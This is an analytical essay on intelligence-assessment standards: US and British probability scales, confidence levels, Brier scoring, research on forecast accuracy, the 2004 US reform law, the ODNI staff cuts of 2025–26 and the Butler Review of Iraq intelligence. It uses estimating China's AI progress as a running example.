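Several of these requirements would have improved the Iraq estimate. Analysts would have had to tell readers that the claim about mobile laboratories depended mainly on one man nobody had vetted, and explain why their view of the nuclear program had changed since December 2000. But describing a source honestly does not ensure that an analyst will notice when the source is lying.

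Under the eighth standard, analysts should state the likelihood, timing and nature of whatever they expect. To express likelihood, they must use one of two sets of seven terms, in which each term, such as "likely" or "probable", corresponds to a percentage range.

### The American and British scales

Britain's Probability Yardstick also has seven steps. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed the first version in the early 2000s, according to the UK government. The office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for British analysts, published the current version in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

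| US term | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
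| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The American ranges share endpoints, so a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British ranges are approximate and have gaps between them, and no British term covers exactly 50%. The scales differ most in the middle, where a British analyst would call a 42% chance a "realistic possibility" and an American would call it "unlikely". The two governments could read each other's papers and think they disagreed when their estimates were the same. "Realistic possibility" is also the kind of phrase that Kent wanted to ban, although the British scale now gives it a numerical range.

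Other allies' scales add to the confusion. The Dutch armed forces use "likely" for 60% to 90%, so they would call an 85% chance "likely", while American analysts would call it "very likely" and British analysts "highly likely".

### How readers interpret the words

An official scale works only if readers know and apply it. In Kent's time, a survey reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" but much disagreement on other expressions. Later research found the same variety, and Dhami's *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (2018) concluded that people differ considerably in the numbers they attach to such words.

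Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the ICD 203 terms in an online experiment with 924 people, published in 2019. Some participants saw the range beside each term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Others could open the full table or hover over a term to see its range, and a control group had no guide. Participants' interpretations matched the official range 66% of the time when the numbers were in the text, compared with 32% in the control group. The table and the hover text did not help much. The participants were not presidents or ministers, who may learn the scale through repeated use, but Kennedy's mistake suggests that leaders can misread such terms too. Agencies that print the scale on a separate page should also put the numbers in the sentence.

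PHIA defends using words by arguing that a figure such as 55% would seem too precise, since most judgments do not come from quantitative data. Canadian analysts gave similar reasons when the former intelligence official Alan Barnes asked them to use numbers. According to Dhami, they also worried that managers would use the numbers to grade them.

*Value of Precision* tested the objection about false precision on nearly 890,000 geopolitical forecasts that people had made as percentages. Rounding the forecasts to steps like those of the official scales made them less accurate, so the forecasters had been making real distinctions that would have been lost in words. This is good evidence for using numbers on questions that are resolved within months, but weaker evidence for using them on questions about technology that has never existed.

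Jeremy Levin presses that point in the *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies* (2025), published by RIEAS, a research institute in Athens. He imagines a man who has accepted four of his last 17 party invitations. An analyst might put the chance that he attends the next party at 24%, but this record does not show whether he would accept a first invitation to a weekend road trip. For such cases, Levin would rather have analysts map their arguments and rate how certain the reasoning makes them. A country's first AI system of a new kind has no track record either, so his objection applies to much of what an agency would want to know about a rival's AI. But leaders who must decide whether to act still need to know how likely the danger is, and if an analyst offers no number, they have to guess what the analyst thinks.

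### Likelihood and confidence

Two judgments can be equally likely to be true but rest on very different evidence, so analysts state a confidence level as well as a likelihood. An ordinary coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and confidence in that figure is high. For a bent coin that nobody has tossed, 50% may still be the best estimate, but confidence is low. If each coin then comes up heads in eight of ten tosses, the estimate for the ordinary coin should hardly move, while the estimate for the bent one might rise to 75%. Leaders considering an attack need both pieces of information, because low confidence means a few more weeks of collection could change the estimate.

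Low confidence does not mean that a judgment is probably false. In 2007, for example, US agencies had only low confidence that a reactor in Syria was part of a weapons program, but that did not mean they thought it unlikely.

The agencies have had trouble keeping the two ideas apart. A paper from the National Intelligence University, written in 2019 and released by ODNI in 2024, found that the 2007 version of ICD 203 required analysts to give a level of confidence but did not define one. Most agencies used high, moderate and low, but applied different criteria. All of them put the most weight on the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether the other side might be deceiving them. The same judgment could therefore be rated "moderate" at one agency and "low" at another. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate"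 by default, so the rating gave readers almost no information.

Senior readers complained, particularly about sentences that contained both a likelihood and a confidence level. In 2013 a deputy to the DNI ordered the NIC and the writers of the president's daily brief to put the two in separate sentences, and the 2015 directive extended the rule to all the agencies. The directive lists several factors that may affect confidence but still does not explain how high confidence differs from moderate. Agencies were issuing new guidance on the subject as late as December 2018. The university's paper proposed four options: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept of confidence, replace it or do nothing.

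The paper also gave an example of a nonsensical pairing, a judgment made with low confidence that one country "almost certainly will invade" another tomorrow. Analysts with such poor evidence should have chosen a likelihood further from certainty. By the same reasoning, adding that confidence is low does not make a dramatic claim about Chinese AI acceptable.

British analysts rate their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where they can, how to reduce it. This explanation is more useful than the ratings, and would be more useful still if analysts also said how far new evidence might move the estimate, for instance from 15% to anywhere between 5% and 40%.

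### The Brier score

With a number and a deadline, anyone can check a forecast against what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which a meteorologist devised for weather forecasts:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a feared event at 15% and another puts it at 90%. If the event does not happen, the first forecast scores 0.15², or about 0.02, and the second scores 0.9², or 0.81. If it does happen, the first scores about 0.72 and the second scores 0.01.

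A single result proves little, but over many forecasts analysts score better by giving honest estimates than by exaggerating to be safe. If 20 such events each have a 15% chance and three of them happen, an analyst who always said 15% averages 0.13, and one who always said 90% averages 0.69. Some researchers add the errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) uses this version, which runs from 0 to 2.

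The phrase "a serious possibility" can't be scored because it doesn't state a probability. The Soviet Union did not invade Yugoslavia in 1951, so Kent's 65% would score 0.42, and his colleagues' forecasts would score between 0.04 and 0.64.

### How accurate intelligence forecasts are

Governments tried to measure the accuracy of their intelligence assessments long before they had a method for doing so. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes a 1951 British review of 36 JIC assessments. The reviewers judged 25 correct, three wrong and eight not yet proved wrong, and admitted that the JIC had worded some "somewhat equivocally". In the 1950s, the CIA tried to work out a "batting average" for its estimates and found it impossible. ODNI's reviewers now grade a sample of papers each year against the tradecraft standards, but they normally leave out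 accuracy because it is hard to determine.

The best evidence comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied reports that 15 government analysts wrote on the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts recorded a probability for each forecast in internal drafts, but the finished reports omitted the numbers. Outside experts then determined what had happened. Of the 1,514 scored forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Predicting the overall frequency of such events every time would have scored 0.24.

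The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called 75% likely happened more often than that, and they were most cautious on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. When the researchers moved the forecasts closer to 0% or 100%, for instance changing 75% to 90%, the average gap between forecast and reality fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

This is the opposite of the Iraq failure, but it does not show that a Canadian office would have avoided that failure. The researchers did not score the quarter of judgments that explained past or present events, and the claim that Iraq wanted the aluminium tubes for centrifuges was that kind of judgment. The researchers also left out about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers, because the wording was too vague or the evidence too mixed to tell whether they had come true. When they added these back with partial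 credit, the average score was still only 0.09.

Mandel and Barnes later examined 3,622 forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, but could score only 2,013 of them. Those forecasts again showed good accuracy but too little confidence, and the ease of the questions did not explain the result.

The American evidence is harder to interpret. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports with a prediction market in which people across the agencies traded on the same questions. The market's probabilities were closer to the outcomes by 0.114 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the reports expressed uncertainty in words, so the researchers asked five experienced analysts to translate them into numbers. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence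 community prediction market...*, objected that these analysts had first stated their own forecasts, which may have influenced how they interpreted the reports. Numerical probabilities in the original reports would have largely avoided this dispute.

Mandel and Irwin (2021) found in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, and so do not know whether they lean towards alarm or complacency. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) found that many American intelligence officers resisted measurement and preferred to have colleagues review their papers critically.

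### Whether analysts follow the standards, and whether it helps

Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin surveyed 108 intelligence professionals for *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence* (2022). They found strong support for every ICD 203 standard and a widespread belief among respondents that their own organisations complied. The survey measured opinions rather than the quality of intelligence papers, and respondents who were more satisfied with their jobs also rated their employer's compliance more highly.

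A former analyst gives a very different account in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*. The author wrote and edited thousands of assessments and recalls that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. Analysts often wrote "likely" and "unlikely" without working through the seven steps, and much of their best work went out in emails and phone calls. The author proposes four broader categories that busy people would use. One person's memory is weak evidence about all the agencies, but it fits ODNI's 2026 threat assessment, which gave no odds on AI. Broader categories would be easier to choose between but would convey less information. An analyst who finds seven terms cumbersome could write a percentage instead.

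Only one of these studies tested whether reports that meet the standards are more accurate. Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, graded 105 reports by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces on seven of the nine American standards. Reports with higher grades tended to have lower (better) Brier scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The grade for considering alternatives had no significant relationship with the Brier score, which matches the disappointing trials of analysis of competing hypotheses. The overall correlation may not be causal, because good trainees may both write better reports and make better forecasts.

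Trainees also used "even chance" badly. Only 28% of the events they described this way happened, when about half should have. Some may have written "even chance" when they meant that they did not know. A leader could take the same phrase in an estimate about AI as a warning that the danger is as likely as not.

### Rewriting a sentence about Chinese AI

Consider the sentence "China may be within a year of AI that automates AI research." Kent listed "may" as a synonym for "possible", so the sentence is true if the chance is 1% and also if it is 90%. It does not identify a laboratory or a level of automation, and nobody could ever show that it was wrong. With invented figures, a version that follows ICD 203 and adds a number might read:

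> It is very unlikely (about 15%) that by 5 December 2027 any laboratory in China will have an AI system that can complete, without human help, at least 80 of a fixed set of 100 AI research tasks, each of which would take a skilled engineer a week. We have low confidence in this judgment because we cannot test unreleased models. We assume they are no more than six months ahead of released models. If they are further ahead, the chance could be as high as 40%.

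Rewriting an estimate with numbers exposes disagreement among analysts. Those who had all accepted "may" would find out, as Kent's board did, that one of them meant 5% and another 60%. It also exposes worst-case error, because an analyst who wants to write "likely" has to defend a figure above 55%. Readers can see which assumption matters most and ask for evidence about it. The number is useful even beside the official term, because "very unlikely" covers both 5% and 20%, and a leader might reasonably treat those two risks very differently.

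An analyst could still follow the official vocabulary and leave the threshold undefined. "It is very unlikely that China will automate AI research by December 2027" contains an approved term and a date, but analysts may disagree about what "automate" means. One may take it to mean that AI writes most of a laboratory's code, and put the chance at 60%. Another may take it to mean that a laboratory needs no human researchers, and put the chance at 3%. If they settle on 15%, the figure is a compromise between answers to two different questions. Officials could later point to any impressive Chinese system and announce that the threshold had been crossed.

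The estimate may answer the wrong question. Leaders who fear a lasting Chinese advantage need to know whether a Chinese laboratory will pass the test first. Suppose there is a 15% chance that one passes it in time, and that if one does, there is an 80% chance that an American laboratory will already have passed it. The chance that a Chinese laboratory passes first is 0.15 × 0.2, or 3%. A paper that reports only the 15% can be accurate, well sourced and correctly worded, but still make the danger look five times as great as it is.

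Standard terms for likelihood and confidence also don't protect against false evidence. Analysts who believed another fabricator like Curveball would write "very likely" and "high confidence" in separate sentences, as the directive requires. They could also avoid the scale by stating a judgment as a fact, as the agencies did in 2002 when they wrote that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The standards forbid analysts to blur judgment and information, but an editor who checks only the likelihood terms will miss the violation.

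Finally, the agency may never learn whether its forecast was right, because the laboratory can keep its best system secret. Analysts could partly solve this by also forecasting results they can check, such as how the next Chinese open-weight model will perform on the same 100 tasks. After a few dozen of these forecasts, the agency would know whether its analysts habitually overrate Chinese models, and could adjust its estimates of the unreleased ones.

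## The 2004 US reform law and the office it created

The DNI can issue standards such as ICD 203 because of a law that Congress passed mainly in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. President Bush signed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* on 17 December 2004, more than three months before the WMD Commission reported on Iraq. The act created the DNI and ODNI and put the NIC under them. It also contained three short sections on the quality of analysis, which were prompted more by the intelligence failure on Iraq.

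### Which parts answered September 11 and which answered Iraq

Before 2004 the Director of Central Intelligence ran the CIA, managed the other intelligence agencies and advised the president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024), the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks wanted someone to lead all the agencies without running the CIA as well. It hoped this person would make the agencies share what they knew. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee (2004) listed terrorism first among the threats its bill was meant to address. Congress also created a National Counterterrorism Center and ordered a new system for sharing information among federal, state and local governments. That system covers terrorism, homeland security and weapons that terrorists might use, so it does not require anyone to share a report about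 a Chinese AI laboratory.

Congress also had the Senate Intelligence Committee's July 2004 report on the Iraq estimate, which criticised the agencies for not using red teams. Section 1017 of the act requires alternative analysis only "as appropriate", which leaves the DNI to decide when a judgment needs a challenge.

Section 1019 requires the DNI to put a person or office in charge of analytic integrity. That person or office must ensure that finished intelligence meets the general requirements now in ICD 203, such as political independence. It reviews papers on topics chosen each year and may not help write any paper, which keeps reviewers from evaluating their own work.

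Section 1020 requires the DNI to name someone within ODNI whom analysts can approach about politicization, bias or poor tradecraft. This person, the analytic ombuds, can counsel them, arbitrate disputes, recommend changes and start inquiries. But Congress required the service only for analysts within ODNI, and most American intelligence analysts work at other agencies, such as the CIA and the DIA.

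### The limits of the DNI's power

The DNI sets priorities for the agencies and directs how they collect, analyse and distribute national intelligence. The DNI also controls how money is allotted within the National Intelligence Program, which pays for strategic intelligence. For fiscal year 2024, the Congressional Research Service put that program at $76.5 billion. Another $29.8 billion went to the Military Intelligence Program, which pays for the armed forces' tactical intelligence. The DNI only takes part in planning that program's budget, and so oversees about 72% of the two programs' combined budget.

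This share exaggerates the DNI's control, because several of the largest agencies, including the National Security Agency and the DIA, belong to the Defense Department. Congress told the president to issue guidelines that would put the DNI's powers into effect without overriding the legal responsibilities of department heads. As passed, the act also let a DNI take money from a department without its head's consent only if the total for the year was below $150 million and below 5% of the department's funds in the program. A DNI who wanted to move $200 million from military satellites to the study of foreign AI would have needed the defense secretary's consent.

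The same division of authority would make another case like Curveball harder to handle. The DNI can order the DIA to vet its informants, but the officers who would vet them work for the defense secretary.

### Checks before an estimate is finished

An NIE starts with a short paper that sets out its questions. A national intelligence officer, the NIC's senior expert on a region or subject, oversees the draft, and analysts from the agencies concerned review it line by line. The agency heads, chaired by the DNI, then approve the text. This process exposes the draft to people with different evidence and expertise. In 2002, however, a similar process produced a majority that agreed about Iraq's nuclear program for incompatible reasons.

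The NIC added a check on sources after the Iraq failure and described it in the published part of a 2007 estimate on Iran. The heads of the main collecting agencies now have to submit formal assessments of the strengths, weaknesses and credibility of the sources behind the critical judgments. In 2002 this would have obliged the DIA's leaders to vouch for Curveball in writing. It would also have given the CIA division chief who doubted him an official way to raise those doubts. But an agency can assess a source only from what it knows, and the DIA had never been allowed to question Curveball. The NIC could have the same problem if a friendly government passed on an informant's account of a secret AI laboratory.

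The *National Security Intelligence Reform Act of 2004*, the first part of the law, rewrote the legal basis of the NIC. It requires NIEs to include the agencies' alternative views, describe the quality of the underlying intelligence and separate evidence from judgment. The 2002 estimate also contained dissents, but in later estimates the NIC explained the reasons for disagreement in the key judgments, which busy readers are most likely to see.

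The joint assessment of foreign interference in the 2020 US election, which the NIC published in March 2021, includes a useful dissent. The majority had high confidence that China had not tried to change the outcome. The national intelligence officer for cyber issues dissented, with moderate confidence that China had taken at least some steps to hurt President Donald Trump's chances. The two sides largely agreed about China's aims but disagreed about whether its actions amounted to election influence, so readers could see exactly what was in dispute.

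### Reviews afterwards and the ombuds

The section 1019 reviewers read papers that agencies have already issued, so they can improve later work but cannot stop a bad estimate from reaching the president. The 2012 version of the section, reproduced by the legal website Justia, required the DNI to report the findings of every review to Congress by 1 December each year. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, omits this requirement, so the findings are now harder to learn. It does require an annual survey of intelligence staff on whether analysis is objective. In 2022 Congress also ordered the DNI to issue a policy on training in analytic standards, according to the U.S. Code's *Collection, Analysis, and Sharing of Intelligence*.

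The best-known published finding by an ombuds also concerns the 2020 election. In January 2021 Barry Zulauf, then the ombuds, reported to the Senate Intelligence Committee that analysts of China had seemed hesitant to describe Chinese actions as interference. Some were reluctant to put their work forward because they disagreed with the Trump administration's policies and did not want to support them. Zulauf considered this a breach of the rule on political independence. Analysts of Russia complained instead that managers were slow to pass on their work because it was unwelcome. Zulauf also found that the two groups had defined influence and interference differently.

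Zulauf's findings are good evidence that an ombuds can detect political bias among analysts as well as pressure from above, but weaker evidence that one can correct an estimate in time, since he reported two months after the election. John Ratcliffe, then the DNI, quickly used the findings to argue that the agencies had underrated China's activities. If an ombuds found the same reluctance among analysts of Chinese AI, officials who wanted a more alarming estimate would probably cite the finding as support for one.

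### The Tren de Aragua assessment

In March 2025 Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law, to deport Venezuelans accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. He argued that Venezuela's government was directing the gang. In April the National Intelligence Council judged that the government probably was not directing it. FBI analysts agreed with most of the assessment but thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate to the United States, and the council included that view in the assessment.

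While the analysts were working, Joe Kent, then acting chief of staff to DNI Tulsi Gabbard, emailed them asking them to rewrite the document so that nobody could use it against her or the president. The council kept its main judgment. In May Gabbard dismissed its acting chair, Michael Collins, and vice chair, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the politicization of intelligence. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged*, the dismissals shook morale.

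The timing does not prove that she fired them because of the assessment, but other analysts had good reason to think so. Several agencies had coordinated the assessment, it recorded the FBI's disagreement, and its main conclusion contradicted the president. The safeguards that protected the text did not extend to the people responsible for it. The 2004 act requires analysis to be independent of political considerations, but as passed it also has the NIC's members serve at the pleasure of the DNI.

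### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Gabbard announced a much larger reorganisation, called ODNI 2.0, in August 2025. ODNI then had nearly 1,850 employees, and officials expected the changes to save more than $700 million a year, according to 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*. NOTUS's *Tulsi Gabbard Says She's Cutting Nearly Half of Her Office's Staff* listed teams on foreign influence, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction among those she planned to eliminate. *Estimating the estimators*, in the newsletter intelligencehistory, noted that she moved some units she considered partisan into the NIC, and the NIC itself to ODNI's headquarters.

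Gabbard left in June 2026 because her husband was ill. Trump made Bill Pulte, a federal housing regulator with no national security experience, acting director. By law the DNI must have "extensive national security expertise", and the principal deputy stands in when the post is empty, but neither provision kept Pulte out. In his first week he fired six people and sent 45 back to the agencies that had lent them, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. One of the network's sources called the cuts thoughtful and methodical.

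After more cuts, the workforce in July was little more than half of the 2,000 or so employed when Trump returned to office, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. The Daily Wire reported that on 28 July, hours before the Senate voted on his successor, Pulte announced a fifth round of cuts and a reduction of about 30% "from Weeks Ago". If he was counting from the 1,300 people whom congressional aides reported in mid-June, about 900 remained, but the exact number is classified.

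The NIC lost about 20 people, including senior officers who oversaw analysis of Russia, China and Europe. Pulte's office also put Will Ruger, the deputy director who effectively led the council, on administrative leave. Losing the senior China officers matters most for AI, because they would have judged what a Chinese laboratory's secrecy meant and whether the evidence justified an alarming estimate.

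The NIC had also been looking for technical help. In March ODNI's *Deputy National Intelligence Officer for Emerging & Disruptive Technologies* (2026) advertised a post at $121,785 to $187,093 a year. A new recruit would find it hard to replace the China experience the council lost.

### Who is in charge now

The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a former federal prosecutor and financial regulator, by 51 to 47, and he took office on 3 August. Palmer (2026), in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*, relayed a New York Times report that Clayton wanted to return ODNI to its traditional work of coordinating the agencies. He disbanded Gabbard's team for declassifying old files and cancelled a plan to turn the office of the official who oversees the president's daily brief into a private dining room.

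Trent Maul, previously the DIA's director for analysis, now leads both the NIC and the daily brief, so an experienced analyst is again running the analytic side, with a smaller staff. ODNI's *Leadership* also lists Allison Curran as chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies and ODNI's director for science and technology. In October Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026) reported that Maul's responsibilities were growing, although ODNI's relations with the CIA and the White House were still tense.

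Congress created the DNI partly because one person had been doing three jobs, but Clayton now holds two policy jobs in addition to being DNI. He had already taken over White House AI policy, as DiMolfetta reported. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reports that in November he also became acting national cyber director until the Senate confirms a permanent one.

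### Was the office bloated and politicised?

The administration had a reasonable case for a smaller ODNI. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that it had grown "far beyond its original mandate" and, according to MeriTalk, proposed capping its full-time staff at 650. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the leading Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, also saw room for responsible reductions, but they objected to large cuts by an acting director without relevant experience. John Sipher, a former CIA officer who has argued for dismantling ODNI, agreed that it should shrink but told The Philadelphia Inquirer that this wasn't the way to do it.

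The size of the office does not explain the losses at the NIC. The council's roughly 20 departures are only about 2% of the jobs ODNI has lost since January 2025, and the council does the coordinating that Clayton wants to restore. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reports that even Gabbard's review found ODNI still had an important role, although officials told the outlet that Trump might still close it.

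The administration also argued that the agencies had become political. ODNI's *ICYMI* (2025) promoted the reorganisation as an end to "the weaponization of intelligence". Zulauf's finding that political views had influenced the work of some China analysts gives this some support. But he identified a breach of a specific standard, which managers could have corrected through training, review or discipline. Gabbard removed the leaders of the whole council soon after it reached an unwelcome conclusion. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, she also selectively declassified material on Russia's role in the 2016 election in ways that supported Trump's views.

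Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who was a director for intelligence programs in Trump's White House, argued in July that a campaign of firings and revoked security clearances teaches analysts that silence is "the only job security" (*What They Want to Hear*, 2026). Myre (2026), in *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community*, found critics who thought Trump was dismantling much of what the government had built since September 11.

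Their fear is plausible, but it is as hard to test as the claims of indirect pressure before the Iraq war. The annual survey of intelligence staff is probably the best available measure, and the congressional committees could compare its results from before and after May 2025.

If analysts of AI are keeping quiet, the estimate of China's progress could be too high or too low. An administration that wants to justify an attack or more spending will welcome a frightening account of that progress, while one that wants credit for keeping America ahead may prefer to hear that China is failing. Analysts who fear for their jobs would have a reason to guess which account their leaders want.

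### What the law guarantees

| Safeguard | Fixed in law | Dependent on people in post |
|---|---|---|
| NIC coordination | The NIC exists to produce NIEs | The DNI chooses and removes its members |
| Dissents | NIEs must include agencies' alternative views | An agency must be willing to disagree |
| Source checks | NIEs must describe the quality of their intelligence | Agency heads must assess their own sources candidly |
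| Alternative analysis | Someone must be responsible for it | Officials decide when it is appropriate |
| Reviews of finished papers | Regular reviews and an annual survey | Managers decide whether to act on the results |
| Analytic ombuds | ODNI must have one | Analysts must dare to complain, and the ombuds must choose to inquire |

A DNI could meet every requirement in the middle column and still produce a poor estimate of a rival's AI program. For example, the NIC might have nobody senior who knows China's laboratories, and nobody might contact the ombuds. The act also does not require a president to ask for an estimate before ordering an attack. In 2002, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee had to request the estimate on Iraq, which the agencies then wrote in less than three weeks.

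Congress could better protect the NIC's chair and the ombuds without taking away the DNI's power to manage them. A president who wants to remove the intelligence agencies' inspector general must give the congressional intelligence committees 30 days' notice and the reasons, and Congress could apply the same rule to these two officials. The rule would not stop a determined administration, but the committees would learn of a dismissal in time to ask what the official had been working on. Congress would also need a rule about vacancies, since a DNI can weaken the council just as easily by leaving its senior posts unfilled.

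## The Butler Review and changes to British intelligence assessment

The British government responded to the Butler Review by changing how it assesses intelligence. It made the changes by administrative decision, not through a law like the American act of 2004, and a later government could undo them the same way. Butler and his colleagues had read several hundred JIC assessments and compared those on Iraq with the intelligence reports behind them, so they could trace how a claim changed as officials passed it on.

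### How the JIC writes an assessment

The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) dates from 1936 and has been part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and the Cabinet, since 1957. Its assessments usually begin with a request from a policy department. After the Assessments Staff and the expert groups finish working on the draft, the JIC settles the text at its weekly meeting. The main conclusions, called Key Judgements, go on the front page.

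In 2002 the JIC normally gave ministers a single conclusion, because officials thought ministers had no use for papers that weighed both sides. It did not state confidence levels. Some readers told the Committee of Privy Counsellors that "intelligence indicates" was meant to be weaker than "intelligence shows", but the drafters had no agreed glossary and used their natural language. Some Key Judgements also left out warnings that appeared later in the text. Hennessy (2004), in *The Lightning Flash on the Road to Baghdad*, reported that from about 2000 a third of JIC papers had a section on what might follow if the analysis was right, but drafters only occasionally added a passage on what might follow if it was wrong.

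### Weak checks on human sources

The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6), which runs Britain's spies abroad, had five main sources on Iraq's weapons. Two of them supplied about two-thirds of the reports it circulated in 2002. One was well placed to report on some subjects but could only pass on hearsay about chemical and biological weapons. The other relied on a new contact, linked to opposition groups, whose reliability SIS seriously doubted after the war. SIS withdrew a third source's reports in July 2003. It continued to trust the remaining two, whose reports had been the least alarming.

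Britain also received Curveball's reports through the foreign service that handled him, and could not question him until after the war. When SIS officers did, they learned that the original reports had left out significant details. By his account, the mobile plants would have made a wet slurry that did not keep for long, so SIS concluded that Iraq had not intended them to produce a stockpile.

Butler attributed some of this to the difficulty of spying on Iraq. Reports passed through several people before they reached SIS, and reliable agents were answering questions about subjects they did not know. But he also blamed the service's own checks. SIS's "Requirements" officers are supposed to test the reports that its operational officers bring in. After budget cuts in the mid-1990s, SIS put both groups under team leaders responsible for producing intelligence and increasingly gave the checking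 to junior staff. The head of SIS defended the merger, saying it made the people who ran agents answerable for accuracy too. Between 1999 and 2001 SIS introduced a tougher system for evaluating sources, but he admitted that the service had lacked the staff to apply it to every case.

Davies (2005) argues in *A Critical Look at Britain's Spy Machinery* that the decline began earlier than Butler thought. SIS decided in 1979 that the Requirements side was too small to be its own directorate, and after the Cold War it cut its staff by a quarter and its senior staff by 40%. A former senior officer told Davies that working beside the operational teams helped the checkers get to know an agent and spot a fabricator. But case officers grow loyal to their agents and overrate them, which is a good reason to have someone else do the checking.

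### The 45-minute claim

The most famous British claim about Iraq, the 45-minute claim, began as a vague report that Iraq needed 20 minutes on average, and 45 at most, to move chemical and biological munitions into place for an attack. The Assessments Staff took this to be the time needed to move battlefield weapons from forward stores to nearby units. A military expert would have expected such times, and a well-organised army might aim to be faster.

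The JIC left this interpretation out of its assessment of 9 September 2002, which stated only that munitions "could be with military units and ready for firing within 20-45 minutes". Some newspapers later assumed that the claim covered ballistic missiles, and Blair said he learned only after the war that it referred to battlefield weapons.

One witness offered the Butler Review a better wording of the 45-minute claim, which said that a source had claimed Iraq might be able to deploy some weapons within 45 minutes, but that the type of weapon, the agent and the circumstances were all unclear. Ministers could have done little with that wording, which suggests that the claim did not belong in the assessment. Butler concluded that the JIC should not have included it without explaining what it was believed to refer to. SIS has since come to doubt one of the links in the reporting chain. But even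 if the report had been true, the JIC's wording would have misled readers, because it attached a precise number to an undefined event.

### Brian Jones and the report he could not see

Brian Jones ran the branch of the Defence Intelligence Staff, part of the Ministry of Defence, that studied nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He came back from leave on 18 September 2002, six days before the government published its dossier, and found his staff worried that parts of it went beyond the evidence. He put their concerns in writing the next day. He objected to the 45-minute claim and wrote that he had seen no intelligence which "shows" that Iraq had produced chemical agents since 1998. He judged that it probably had, and he wanted the dossier to say "probably".

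His managers told him that a report he had not seen justified the stronger wording. SIS had issued it on 11 September from "a new source on trial", who claimed that Iraq was speeding up production and building more facilities. To protect him, SIS showed the report to very few people, all of them senior. The head of SIS told Blair about the source on 12 September and warned that he was unproven. The few people in British intelligence who could judge the report on technical grounds never saw it. After the war, the man named as the origin of the information denied having provided it, and SIS withdrew the source's reports.

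Butler accepted that SIS had reason to be careful and that senior officials may sometimes overrule specialists on points of detail. But he found that Jones had been right on both counts and that SIS could have shown the report to experts. By keeping it from them, SIS also lost the advice of the people best able to assess its new source. A spy's report of a breakthrough in a Chinese AI laboratory would be just as sensitive, and the engineers who could assess it might not work for the government.

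### How worst cases lost their labels

The Butler Review praised the JIC's work on Iraq's nuclear program, in which the drafters had considered other explanations at each important stage and pointed out their own past mistakes. It found the assessments of chemical and biological weapons less sure, and "in some areas worst case". The same committee approved both, so the difference probably came from the subject. A plant that makes chemical or biological agents can look like an ordinary factory, so analysts had to rely more on inference, and they tended to conclude that weapons existed.

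The JIC sometimes had good reason to assume the worst. Butler thought it would have been highly irresponsible to send troops into Iraq on the assumption that they would not face chemical weapons. The drafters usually labelled a worst-case estimate when they first made it but tended not to repeat the label in later papers. Butler saw a risk that such estimates, "shorn of their caveats", would become the "prevailing wisdom". Officials then tested Iraq's declarations against these estimates, so even a truthful declaration would have seemed to fall short.

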